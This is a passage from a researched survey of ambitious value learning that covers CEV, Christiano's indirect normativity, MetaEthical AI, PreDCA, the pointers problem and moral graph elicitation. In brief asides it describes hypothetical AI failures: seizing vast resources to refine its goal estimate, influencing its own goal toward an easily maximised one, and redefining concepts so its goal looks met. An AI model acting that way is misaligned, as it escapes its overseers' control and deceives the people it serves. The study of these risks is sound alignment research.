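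LessWrong's *Extrapolated volition*, which describes a version for one person, adds that the model should have time to consider more arguments, as long as they don't hack its brain. For example, a rotating pattern of pixels might change someone's mind without giving them a reason. The person's own standards are supposed to distinguish valid arguments from such tricks, but those standards may also change as the person reflects. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* objects more broadly that nobody has a theory of what in a person can become wise. Without one, it is hard to know what a model must contain for extra knowledge and time to improve its judgement.

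### When the extrapolation scatters

Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is unpredictability. The model might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can calculate.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. A person is muddled if they would reject a banana when given one and complain when not given one.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

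"Coherent" means that many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. For one person, the nearest equivalent is agreement between the different people they might become. The system needs more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent something. Suppose a person's distant future selves have an 80% chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons the present person can't understand. Yudkowsky would not want the system to fill the person's life with cheesecake, but he thinks it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the essay, he had doubts about building these rules into the first version, since a constant need for compromise could make a poor first version hard to replace.

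When a person's future depends on decisions they have not yet made, the system should leave the options open and wait. If spread and muddle become too great, it should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

This is a sensible precaution, but it departs from ambitious value learning as Shah defined it. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, including those where the extrapolation scatters. A system that waits or shuts down has only a partial account of the person's values and a rule for handling the gaps. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* also recommends CEV only for an extremely advanced system, built by people who are extremely confident they can align it with complicated goals.

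### Christiano's hypothetical deliberation

Yudkowsky left the extrapolation procedure largely undefined, although he wanted something a computer could approximate. He later used chess to explain why a precise definition helps. Telling a program to make wise moves gives it nothing to work with, but a precise definition of winning lets a programmer approximate perfect play, even though no computer can search every possible game.

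Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to give human values a definition of this kind. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for specifying a way to identify the right values without listing them. The definition has three main parts:

1. A model of a particular person's mind, detailed enough to stand in for the person.
2. A hypothetical environment in which that person can deliberate for a very long time with extremely powerful computers.
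3. A rule that the utility function is whatever the person eventually decides on.

Together these describe a program that would compute the utility of an outcome if someone ran it for long enough. The AI system only has to reason about the program's probable output without running it, much as a mathematician can reason about a number without writing it out. For example, seven to the power of a trillion has about 845 billion digits, but its last digit must be 1, because the last digits of successive powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1 and a trillion is divisible by four.

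The system would be uncertain about many of the person's conclusions, but it could account for that uncertainty when choosing what to do. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that the person would rate a drastic plan 10 and a 10% chance that they would rate it −1,000. The plan's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91, so if doing nothing is worth 0, the system would do nothing instead. A fairly weak system could start with rough estimates and improve them as it became more capable, while the definition stayed the same.

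Christiano presented this as the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously have terrible consequences. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Its precision also made it easier for others to find specific faults.

One fault, which Christiano later named as a basic concern, is that a system able to acquire power might not be able to reason about such an abstract definition. He had hoped that if people can roughly predict what the process would produce, an equally intelligent system could too, perhaps by watching people or asking them. But the system might also decide it needs a better estimate and take over enormous resources to calculate one. If its calculations simulated people in full detail, the simulated people might be able to suffer.

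The person inside the definition could also fail. They would have to be intelligent enough to use their resources well, and stay sane in conditions unlike any a human has lived in. The definition accepts their final answer even if they have become deluded, so Sobel's objection about the mad advisor applies here too.

Another danger is that the AI system could influence its own goal. The person would have computers powerful enough to predict what the system will do, and might consider those predictions when choosing the utility function. The system could then have an incentive to behave in whatever way leads the person to choose a function that is easy to maximise. The obvious remedy is to give the person no information from the system and have them avoid simulating it, but a careful person would want to check what the system would do with their answer before giving it.

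*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano formalised only how to hand the problem over, and left the extrapolation itself to simulated people. It favours identifying the human decision procedure through neuroscience, then idealising it by the procedure's own criteria. That would tell researchers more about what values are. Christiano's approach lets researchers write down the goal before finishing the philosophy, but it works only if the simulated people can finish it.

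Asking a language model what a person would want after long reflection would be an easy way to estimate the result, but it may not work. Commenters on *Alignment*, which considers telling an AI system to do what its user would have wanted, doubted that prompting would be enough for a model trained only to predict text. People have written plenty of fiction about what a wise AI system would say, so a good predictor would imitate that fiction, and a better predictor would imitate it more convincingly.

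### The order of the arguments

All these proposals assume that reflection would lead a person to one particular set of values. It may lead to different values if the order in which the person hears arguments affects which arguments they accept.

What a person would want after reflection may depend on which arguments they accept first. Someone deciding whether to spend their savings on themselves or give them to strangers might encounter two arguments. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe one by the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, that evolution undermines people's self-interested values but not their concern for everyone's welfare. The other might be that a life has no point unless people care specially about their own projects. Someone who accepts the evolutionary argument first may dismiss the second as a product of evolution,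 while someone who accepts the second first may find the evolutionary argument interesting as history but irrelevant to what to do.

Suppose arguments A and B each have a strength of 5 for a person who has heard neither. The person accepts any argument stronger than 4, and accepting one weakens the other by 2. If they hear A first, they accept it and then reject B, whose strength has fallen to 3. If they hear B first, they accept B and reject A. Hearing both arguments again changes nothing. The person has the same information in both cases, so Railton's requirement of full information does not determine which version of the person is the advisor.

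Under Bayes' rule, evidence about facts should lead to the same conclusion in any order, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. There is no agreed equivalent for arguments about what to care about, so a person whose conclusions depend on the order of those arguments hasn't clearly made an error of reasoning. Presenting the arguments in every order isn't practical, since ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders, and someone would still have to decide how to combine the results.

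Armstrong and Mindermann noted that people's judgements of their own values shift with the order of the questions. This is some evidence that order matters in ordinary life, but it doesn't show that the effect would survive years of careful thought. In the discussion under Shah's definition, one participant hoped that, without outside pressure, the order of arguments would very rarely make something he now considers very important completely unimportant. Shah agreed with the more modest claim that a person who hears convincing argument A but not B could end up with different life goals from one who hears B but not A.

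CEV handles path dependence better than Christiano's definition does. If Fred would favour giving his savings away in half of his possible futures and keeping them in the other half, CEV counts this as spread, and the system should leave the choice to him. In Christiano's scheme, the person deliberates once and gives a single answer, which doesn't show that a different mood on the first morning might have led to another. A sensible person would know this and could use the computers to compare many copies of themselves, each hearing the arguments in a different order. They would then need a rule for combining the copies' conclusions, and their choice of rule could depend on what they had read first.

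*Distinctions when discussing utility functions* also raises the possibility that different ways of idealising a person never converge, however long they run. One defence of CEV is that they may not need to. A supporter imagined 1,000 copies of Christiano living together comfortably forever and acting on a plan only when a large majority agreed. Slightly different versions of this arrangement might steer the world in different directions, but the supporter would be happy with one chosen at random. Another reader suggested using only a moderate amount of extra intelligence and time, in the hope that the extrapolations would agree on a general direction before they diverged.

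Both defences rest on the hope that most sincere reflection leads somewhere good. That is plausible if the possible results differ the way thriving cities do, but less so if some arguments lead people to abandon something the rest of us consider essential. Nobody knows how common such arguments are.

### Letting the person choose the conditions

In the discussion under Shah's definition, Wei Dai proposed a two-stage scheme. The system would first learn how a person wants to live while they work out their values. The person might want a safe and supportive place to think, other people to talk to, and help with philosophical problems, without anything else trying hard to influence them. The system would then predict a range of future lives that fit these wishes and learn the person's values only from those lives.

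This lets the person decide which influences on their reflection are fair. For example, they could ask to hear arguments in a random order or only from people who believe them. In Christiano's scheme, whoever writes the definition chooses the starting conditions.

Shah objected that this too is a mistake model, since it trusts what people say about how they want to live. Dai agreed that his own wishes were unreliable. He wanted freedom from manipulation only because he didn't know how to safely let an AI system argue with him about his values. If he knew how, he might let it and save himself the trouble. Shah accepted that the system would therefore not learn the true utility function, but thought it might come close enough for a great future.

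The system also needs a mistake model for the second stage. A dieter with a supportive home and plenty of time to think may still eat cake at parties, so the system needs a way to tell which parts of even a well-chosen life to trust. It also needs a rule for disagreement between the chosen lives. If the person ends up in favour of giving the savings away in 60 of 100 lives and keeping them in the other 40, the system could follow the majority, split the money or wait, and the person may never have thought to say which.

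## Finding values in the workings of the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers only what people do, so some researchers look for values in the brain processes that produce the behaviour.

In a psychological test called Less Is More, children see one tray with five treats and another with two, and receive the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. If their choices defined their values, these children would prefer two treats to five. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) uses this case to argue that a definition of values has to describe what goes on inside the person.

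### Values as learned concepts

Sotala starts from the distinction in reinforcement learning between reward, which an agent gets now, and the value of a state, which is the reward the agent can expect from there on. A restaurant door gives no reward itself, but it has a high value for a hungry person who knows what is behind it. An agent can't learn the value of every possible situation separately, so it has to group similar ones, and Sotala suggests that humans do this with concepts. Sotala defines a person's values as concepts that cover situations in which they have received rewards, and that they have come to value for their own sake. The brain stores how good or bad each concept is at least partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with it.

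Several findings fit this picture. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when they lack salt they start to want it, even before they have tasted it while deprived. Their feelings about salt depend on what their bodies need, as the output of a value function should. Fear also spreads backwards from its source. Someone afraid of snakes may refuse a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest one. A reinforcement learner similarly passes the value of a state back to the states that lead to it. More distant evidence comes from DeepMind's 2015 system for playing Atari games, which represented some Space Invaders screens that looked different as similar because they had similar values.

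Other theories could explain the same findings, and Sotala acknowledges that the definition is too vague to make new predictions. It also doesn't explain why people act against their higher-order desires. For example, a drug user who wants to quit may feel bad about being a user, yet still give in to the craving. Sotala had not yet considered the neuroscience in depth, including evidence that the brain may have several systems for learning from reward.

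The finding that wanting and liking depend on separate processes in the brain does play a large part. An intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala treats liking as the better guide to values because wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion. This seems right for Bob the smoker if he no longer enjoys cigarettes, but wrong for someone who wants to finish a marathon and dislikes every mile. A brain scan might distinguish the two signals, but a system would still need a normative assumption to choose between them.

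Sotala's proposed value learner would first identify a person's sources of reward, such as food, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it could estimate how much reward the person would get from living in it. The highest reward might come from rewiring the person's brain, so the system would also judge its own actions by the person's present values. It would not be allowed to do the rewiring if the person would now disapprove of it.

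### MetaEthical AI

June Ku's proposal, MetaEthical AI, defines the step from brain to values much more precisely. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019) presents the proposal as code for an infinitely powerful computer. The code takes in a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. It interprets each brain as a decision algorithm, works out what that algorithm would value if it followed its own standards better, and combines the results into a goal for an AI system.

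A decision algorithm contains beliefs, a utility function and a way of choosing actions. It can also contain higher-order utility functions, which rate ways of valuing and deciding. Bob's wish that he didn't crave cigarettes would belong there. To interpret a brain, the system needs a map f from brain states to states of the algorithm. If B is the physical process that takes the brain from one state to the next, and D is the corresponding step of reasoning, the map must satisfy

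f(B(s)) = D(f(s))

for every brain state s. Suppose f interprets a state of Bob's brain as wanting cigarettes and believing that the corner shop is shut. If D leads from there to a decision to try the petrol station, then Bob's brain must physically move into a state that f interprets as that decision.

Many maps could pass this test. Ku (2019), in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, chooses the one that best meets some further requirements:

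- The algorithm gives a compressed description of how the brain changes.
- Its beliefs are coherent.
- It chooses suitable means to its ends, in both its ordinary and its higher-order utility functions.
- It explains as much of the brain as possible in terms of decisions.

The middle two requirements are a form of what philosophers call charity, a preference for interpretations that make people reasonable. Together, the requirements should exclude the degenerate explanations from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. In one, the person always does what they like least, so they would be choosing the worst means to their ends. In another, the person wants nothing and acts from habit, so the algorithm explains hardly any of their behavior as a decision. A utility function that rewards whatever the person does is harder to exclude, because it makes them perfectly rational. But the function would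 have to contain a complete list of their actions, and the brain would need states that correspond to consulting that list.

Charitable interpretation tends to treat a persistent mistake as a preference. For example, a dieter who eats cake most evenings looks more rational if we assume they value cake. To correct this, the second stage of Ku's method applies the dieter's higher-order standards.

In that stage, the system simulates all the ways the person might go on from here and combines the utility functions they end up with. A continuation counts for more if it better satisfies the person's own standards for what to value, if it is still recognisably the same person, and if it is likely. In symbols, with W for the rule that combines the utility functions,

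U* = W(utility functions of all continuations c, weighted by standards(c), identity(c) and likelihood(c)).

Suppose for illustration that the three weights multiply. In one future, with a likelihood of 20%, Bob thinks about smoking by his own standards and loses the craving. This future scores 0.9 for meeting his standards and 0.9 for identity, so its overall weight is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.16. In the other, with a likelihood of 80%, he never thinks about it and keeps the craving. This future scores 0.1 for his standards and 1 for identity, so its overall weight is 0.08. The first future counts for about twice as much, even though it is less likely. But the result depends on how the designer scores each factor. If the second future scored 0.3 for his standards, its overall weight would be 0.24 and the craving would prevail.

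One commenter asked how the system would recognise a distortion, since the same tendency could be a bias in one person and a taste in another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards, such as a change caused by noise or mere association. Another commenter pointed out that the combining rule only ranked outcomes, which isn't enough to choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that the utility functions would also have to cover gambles.

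The code could not run on any real computer. Ku knew of only one uncomputable part, the measure of compression, and thought an approximation could replace it. The rest is computable, but might take "super-duper exponentially exponential" time. About 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, had automated tests. The definition is precise enough to criticise, but because the code cannot be run, nobody can check whether it gives sensible values for even one person.

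In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), a reader asked what advantage Ku's approach had over Christiano's hypothetical deliberation. Ku replied that Christiano's method simulates the whole person, biases included, and that it is cleaner to understand a person's reasoning about values and extrapolate only that. The two methods differ less than this suggests, because MetaEthical AI also runs the whole person forward, then gives less weight to the versions that went wrong. Ku had earlier tried to extract people's standards from the brain and apply them directly, but concluded that the brain was too messy and that the system would have to simulate continuations.

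In comments collected on a profile page, Ku accepts that a practical system would estimate values from ordinary data about people instead of reading their brains. The formal definition would specify what the system was estimating. Ku also thinks that a superintelligence needs better ethics than any human has, because even the most virtuous people of the past had moral flaws that are obvious now.

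### PreDCA

Ku's system starts with a set of brains. Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, instead wants an AI system to find the people for itself in a description of the physical world. Her protocol is called PreDCA, for precursor detection, classification and assistance.

The system first has to know which programs the world is running. To find out, it considers what would change if a program gave a different output. *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) gives the example of a robot that moves left if program P outputs 0 and right if it outputs 1. The world is running P because P's output affects what happens in it. A person's decision-making also counts as a running program, since their decisions affect what their body does. The test requires infra-Bayesianism, a version of probability theory that lets an agent be uncertain between whole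 sets of probabilities, because with ordinary probabilities nearly every program would count as running.

The next step is to find out which programs are agents and what they pursue. For a program G and a candidate utility function U, Kosoy's original measure is

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well as G, by the standard of U].

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as G, then g is 10. But a sufficiently contrived goal would give any behaviour a high score, so the formula penalises complexity. With K(U) for the length in bits of the shortest program that describes U,

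P(U) ∝ 2^(g(G | U) − K(U)).

Soto illustrates this with Alice, who takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket of produce. Suppose the basket holds plenty of each of 16 kinds, four of them red, and that a random policy picks each item blindly. The complexities in the table are only for illustration.

| Alice's goal | Random pickers who do at least as well | g | K | g − K |
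|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick red things | 1 in 256 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Pick these four things in this order | 1 in 65,536 | 16 | 18 | −2 |
| Nothing in particular | All | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Avoid red things | All | 0 | 4 | −4 |

"Pick red things" is 128 (2⁷) times as probable as the exact list. The list fits Alice's behaviour perfectly, but describing one sequence out of 65,536 generally takes at least 16 bits, which cancels the advantage. The last two goals are simple, but Alice is no better at them than someone picking at random. The formula thus rejects versions of all three degenerate explanations (the greedy, the indifferent and the anti-greedy) without anyone labelling mistakes.

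It does so by assuming that people are good at getting what they value. The dieter eats cake on eight evenings out of ten and fruit on the other two. Someone who tossed a coin each evening would eat cake at least that often 5.5% of the time, and would eat fruit at least twice 98.9% of the time. If the two goals are equally simple, the formula favours cake by 18 to one. Kosoy suspects that a developed version of the theory would count some of a person's inner mental life as behaviour. The dieter's plans and regrets could then be evidence too, which might change the result.

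Once the system has found the agents, it has to work out which one is its user. The candidates are its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. These include the person who switched it on, but also their cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and distant aliens, who could have invaded. To narrow the list, the system looks for the agent with the closest causal connection to it, such as someone in the same room who can see everything on its screen. It then works towards the utility function that this person had before the system was switched on. Changing the person afterwards would not change the system's goal, so it has no incentive to do so.

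One reader noticed a flaw in the original formula. If random policies choose each action blindly, g for the goal "act exactly as this person does" rises with every action, while the length of a program describing the person's brain stays the same. If that program is a billion bits long and the person makes two billion yes-or-no choices, this goal would score a billion. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) gives a measure that avoids this. Roughly, the measure is the length of the shortest program that does as well as the agent, minus the combined length of the goal and the agent's prior beliefs. For exact imitation, both lengths are about a billion bits, so the score is close to zero.

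The newer measure also has problems. In the comments on Kosoy's article, one reader pointed out that a program that checks every possible plan and takes the best one can be very short, so a superb planner could get a low score. Kosoy agreed, and expects a realistic measure to take running time into account. Another reader questioned her conjecture that a perfect agent's behaviour essentially determines its utility function. She conceded that it was false as stated, because two utility functions can differ on what follows an action the agent never takes and still produce the same behaviour. For example, the choices of someone who never gambles might not show how they would rank the possible results of gambling. These gaps matter because a powerful system will often have options that its user never had.

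More generally, Kosoy recognises that her method can recover a utility function accurately only from an almost perfect agent, who has little need of help. With an ordinary person, errors in the inferred function might cancel out the benefit of having a more competent helper pursue it. She hopes a helper with much more computing power than the person could still do better.

Kosoy answers the objection that humans don't have utility functions by saying that calling an AI system "good" or "safe" already assumes people have fairly well-defined values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which is also slightly vague, because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. Astronomers can ignore the vagueness because every sensible definition puts the centre in nearly the same place. It is much less clear that every sensible way of attributing a utility function to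 a person would lead a powerful system to do nearly the same thing.

PreDCA is still an informal plan. It would need a finished theory of agents, which is still mostly undone, and an AI system built to fit that theory. Kosoy says she doesn't know how the agent detector would work out in practice for humans. She has since renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation and then Computational Superimitation. An earlier version of its framework implied that no world, however much suffering it contained, could be worse than nothing existing. Kosoy now thinks she has a satisfactory way to remove that implication. The most recent papers she lists are mainly about learning theory, the foundation the protocol needs first.

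### What a brain state is about

Knowing how a brain works may not be enough to know what its owner values. In *Machines learning values* (2020), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that we usually can't tell the particular content of a machine's values by looking at its state. The same problem arises for minds, and philosophers have long debated whether purely physical facts determine what a thought is about.

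A reader of Ku's talk made the point with a thermostat in which a metal spring bends with the temperature and closes a switch. The same spring and switch keep a room warm if connected to a heater and cool if connected to an air conditioner, so you can't tell which they do by examining the thermostat alone. The reader thought people were similar. Someone who first met a human with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states, while someone who met humans in their ancestral environment might conclude that they value nutritious food and healthy babies, even though the brains could be much the same.

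Ku replied that a thought's meaning can depend on how the brain reasons with it. The simplest thoughts refer to a person's own sensations. A thought is about something outside the person if the brain treats the thought as standing for "the cause of these sensations" and reasons accordingly, for example by expecting the thing to still be there when the person looks away. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to the same animals and still mean different things, so Ku concludes that meaning involves more than what a thought refers to.

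The reader then asked for whom this would be the better explanation. A being that could predict every particle in someone's brain wouldn't need to attribute beliefs or desires to them. The reader would want such a being to use the person's own standards for deciding when someone has a desire. Ku's account offers a definite rule, which may be a good one, but a physical description of the brain doesn't by itself give a system a reason to adopt that rule over another.

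The choice of rule for deciding what a brain pattern means can make a large difference to what a system does. Suppose a man loves his mother, and a pattern in his brain becomes active when he sees her. It would also become active if he saw a perfect robot copy of her. If the pattern means "my mother", he would be mistaken about the copy, and replacing her with it would be a disaster. If it means "my mother or anything I can't tell from her", he would not be mistaken, and a system could replace her without going against his values.

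In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner argues that theories that base meaning on an agent's past learning or evolution have long struggled in such cases to give a thought a definite meaning while also allowing it to be wrong. The man has never met a robot copy, so his past does not clearly exclude one. Buckner proposes a forward-looking theory instead. Here, one could consider how the man would react on discovering the copy. He would probably be horrified, which favours the first meaning. But his reaction might depend on how he found out, so a system would again have to decide which future version of him to trust.

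### The pointers problem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a closely related difficulty the pointers problem. People value things in their model of the world, not raw sensory observations. A mother who wants her son to be safe abroad is glad to get cheerful messages from him, but she would not want a system to fake them. Her son's safety is a latent variable, which she infers but never observes directly. To serve her, the system has to find what that variable corresponds to in its own model, which may describe the world in completely different terms.

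Sometimes a thing that a person values corresponds to nothing in a more accurate model of the world. Suppose a woman believes that her late father's spirit lives in the family house, and she wants it to be at peace. In her model, a restless spirit makes the floorboards creak at night and makes her dream about him. In an AI system's better model, the boards creak because the house cools after dark, and she dreams about her father after thinking of him. This model predicts everything hers did but contains no spirit. Her utility function still depends on whether the spirit is at peace, so the system has to attach that value to something else or drop it.

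| What the value attaches to in the new model | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Ignores the wish |
| The creaking | Repairs the floorboards |
| Her feeling that her father is at peace | Encourages her belief, true or not |
| What her father wanted while he was alive | Looks after the house as he would have liked |

In the old model, she had no reason to choose among these, because a spirit at peace meant a quiet house, a calm daughter and a contented father. She might choose the last if someone explained the situation to her, but that would be a new judgement, not one contained in her old values. The concepts that Armstrong's group studied broke down because the world changed, whereas here only the description of the world has improved. More widely shared values could have the same problem. Many people want to survive, but a complete theory of the brain might contain nothing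 that matches the single, lasting self they have in mind.

Ku's proposal doesn't yet address this, since it assumes that someone supplies the basic terms for describing the world. Kosoy's theory can accommodate it by representing a person's way of describing the world as an incomplete model, together with a translation from the system's detailed model into the person's. The reward depends on the translated state. This would work for the absent son, because the detailed model contains facts about where he is and how he is doing. For the father's spirit, someone would still have to answer the original question of which physical states translate as "at peace".

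Soto suggests that PreDCA might solve the pointers problem because it favors simple utility functions. A person's errors don't correspond to anything in physical reality, so a function that includes them should be more complex than one that captures what the person really cares about. This is plausible when the error only makes the description longer. But the simplest physical substitute for the spirit may well be the creaking, and the daughter would not want a system to respond by repairing the floor.

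Petersen points out a danger in letting a system improve its own concepts. No system can track every particle, so it has to choose which features of the world are relevant, partly based on its goals. A system whose goal is more paperclips could learn to describe the world in a way that helps it make more of them, or in a way that makes it look as though there are already more. Petersen compares this to wishful thinking. A system that had to redefine "at peace" would have the same incentive to choose the definition that is easiest to satisfy.

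### Natural abstractions

Wentworth hopes that most of the concepts people care about won't disappear, because different minds will tend to form the same ones. A balloon contains an enormous number of gas molecules, but almost everything that they do has no effect that anyone could detect from across the room. What matters at a distance is a short summary, such as the temperature and pressure. In symbols, if X is the full state of the molecules, S(X) is the summary and Y is anything far away, then

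P(Y | X) = P(Y | S(X)).

Once a mind knows the summary, knowing about the individual molecules would not improve its predictions about distant things. Wentworth calls such summaries natural abstractions. Any mind with limited memory has a reason to use them, whether it evolved or was trained on a computer. Human learning offers some support for this idea, since a child can learn the word "dog" from a few examples, which would be very hard if all possible ways of grouping objects were equally likely.

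If "tree", "person" and "safe" are natural abstractions, an advanced AI system will already have them, and the remaining task is to find them inside it. Wentworth still follows this strategy in *The Plan* (2025). He wants to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI system's internal concepts reliably, then look among them for a good target and point the system's planning at it. Nobody would need to scan the brains of the people whose values are at stake or write a definition of "person" by hand.

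Sotala's account of values gives a reason for doubt. If human concepts group situations by the rewards they bring, a mind with different rewards may group them differently. The Atari system placed similar-looking screens far apart when their values differed, and an agent with different rewards would presumably have arranged them differently. The concept of temperature is useful to almost any mind, but "embarrassing", "sacred" and "delicious" may be useful mainly to creatures with human feelings. An AI system that predicts people would probably learn these concepts too, as facts about people, but it could learn them in a different form, as Steiner argued about "healthy".

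Even if a concept is a natural abstraction, an AI system would still have to decide how it applies to new cases, such as whether a plastic tree that grows counts as a tree. The father's spirit is not a natural abstraction, because it has no effects to summarise. The system would have that concept only as part of its model of what the daughter believes.

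## Asking people for their values: the moral graph

A system that can't read people's values from their brains can still ask for them. But people tend to answer with slogans, rules or goals, and in Ellis and Huang's experiment, participants' written instructions predicted their choices less well than their earlier choices did. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces a different method, moral graph elicitation. A chatbot asks a person what they pay attention to when they make a choice that matters to them, and writes up the answer as a value. Other people then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. The resulting graph is a training target for language models shared by everyone, so it combines many people's values and doesn't give a utility function for any one of them.

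### Value cards

Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are merely instrumental. Someone who wants to reconnect with a friend over dinner might look for a restaurant that is open and suits intimate conversation. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because being open has nothing to do with what the person cherishes.

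A value card has a title, a short summary and a list of things the person attends to when choosing. An item belongs on the list only if the person considers attending to it part of living well. This format separates values that share a name. For example, three of the cards could be called "honesty". One lists doubts about the evidence for a claim, another precise phrasings that the listener won't misinterpret, and the third bodily sensations that show whether the speaker means what they are saying.

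OpenAI's GPT-4 conducted the interviews. If someone gave a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule protects, when the person had lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to.

One participant considered how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. She first answered that abortion is murder and the girl shouldn't do it. The chatbot then asked about a hard decision in which her faith had guided her. She recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant. She would have had an abortion then because she was more concerned about herself, and she was scared and hadn't considered the full outcome. Now she thinks about how others would feel and looks to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot used these answers to write a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

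The participant accepted the card, but only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was about its interactions with her. This misdescribed the study, which was meant to produce a shared target. She repeated her condition and the interview ended. The card omits both her condition and the feelings of other people, which she had said she pays attention to.

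### Judging which value is wiser

Edges connect the cards to form a moral graph. Each edge means that, in a particular context, most participants considered one value wiser than another. Here, value A is wiser than value B if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B in that context, either because A clarifies what was important about B or because A balances B with other things that matter.

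One of the study's questions came from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework. Some participants valued inspiring discipline and others valued igniting curiosity. GPT-4 proposed that both were really about achievement and personal growth, then wrote a story connecting them. In the story, someone worn out by strict routines has a conversation about astronomy, then researches it for hours without needing discipline. Participants agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain in wisdom when motivation is the problem. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, since moving between those would only change what the person focuses on.

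The story may have strongly influenced how participants voted. They might have voted for an edge in the opposite direction if they had read about a child who loved astronomy until the first page of equations and finished the course only because of a strict routine. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people, and suggest using participants' real experiences instead. Today's language models would probably conduct better interviews than GPT-4 did, but they could also write more persuasive stories.

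The researchers used PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, to find the wisest values. Each value passes part of its score to the values that people judged wiser. Suppose people judged curiosity wiser than discipline, and patience wiser than curiosity. If every value starts with 1 point and passes on 85% of its score, curiosity gets 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85 and patience gets 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57. Patience comes first, although nobody compared it with discipline. The method assumes that judgements carry over from one pair to the next, but the researchers have evidence for only one such step.

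### What the participants endorsed

The study recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions: the one about abortion, the one about homework, or a request to describe the weapons used by the rioters of January 6. The median participant took 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 edges.

| Result | Share of participants |
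|---|---|
| Reached a value card | 97% |
| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Thought their value ended up in a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| Gained respect for the other participants | 75.2% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

People who began with ideological statements felt as well represented as everyone else. Two comparison groups of 300 people used pol.is, a website where participants vote on each other's comments, and rated it lower.

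Some evidence also suggests that the graph can bring out expertise. In 60 interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. The evidence covers only one value, which came up in just 22% of those interviews.

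Participants also approved of cards for their question about as often when the cards came from a different question (38.3%) as when they came from the same one (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues took this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are too general to distinguish between situations, which would count against another of the researchers' aims.

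The ratings are good evidence that people recognised themselves in the cards and accepted the procedure. They are weaker evidence about people's actual values, because the study didn't test whether the cards matched what participants do. The chatbot also suggested much of the wording, and people easily agree with sympathetic descriptions of themselves. A dieter might sincerely approve of one card about enjoying food with friends and another about looking after their body, and still not know which value to follow when offered cake.

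Elsewhere, the paper describes the 89% who thought their value's position was fair as endorsing the winning value over their own. These are different judgements, because a person can accept the result of a fair vote and still think the other side is wrong.

Moral graph elicitation also contains a mistake model. It treats what people say about their meaningful choices as reliable, sets aside the rest, and lets a majority decide when one value improves on another. The edges therefore resemble the labelled examples that Armstrong hoped would be enough to teach a learner about bias. But the labels come from a group, and an individual may disagree with them. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent system could one day add its own values and edges for people to check, but people would then be judging stories written by a system far more persuasive than GPT-4.

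### The case against preferences

Most systems that learn from people collect preferences instead of values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors argue that preferences are the wrong basic unit because people construct them from reasons and values. A preference ranks one option above another without showing why, so it gives a system little help in predicting what the person would endorse when the options are new. Two people may both prefer a blunt doctor to a tactful one, the first because they value honesty and the second because they want a short appointment. If the blunt doctor starts talking at length, only the first person will still prefer that doctor.

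Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as helpfulness and beauty, then weighs the results against each other as far as they can, and finally chooses. The second stage may not rank every option. Suppose someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where they risk poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither, without considering the two equally good. If the options were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in one country would decide the choice, but many people would still be undecided.

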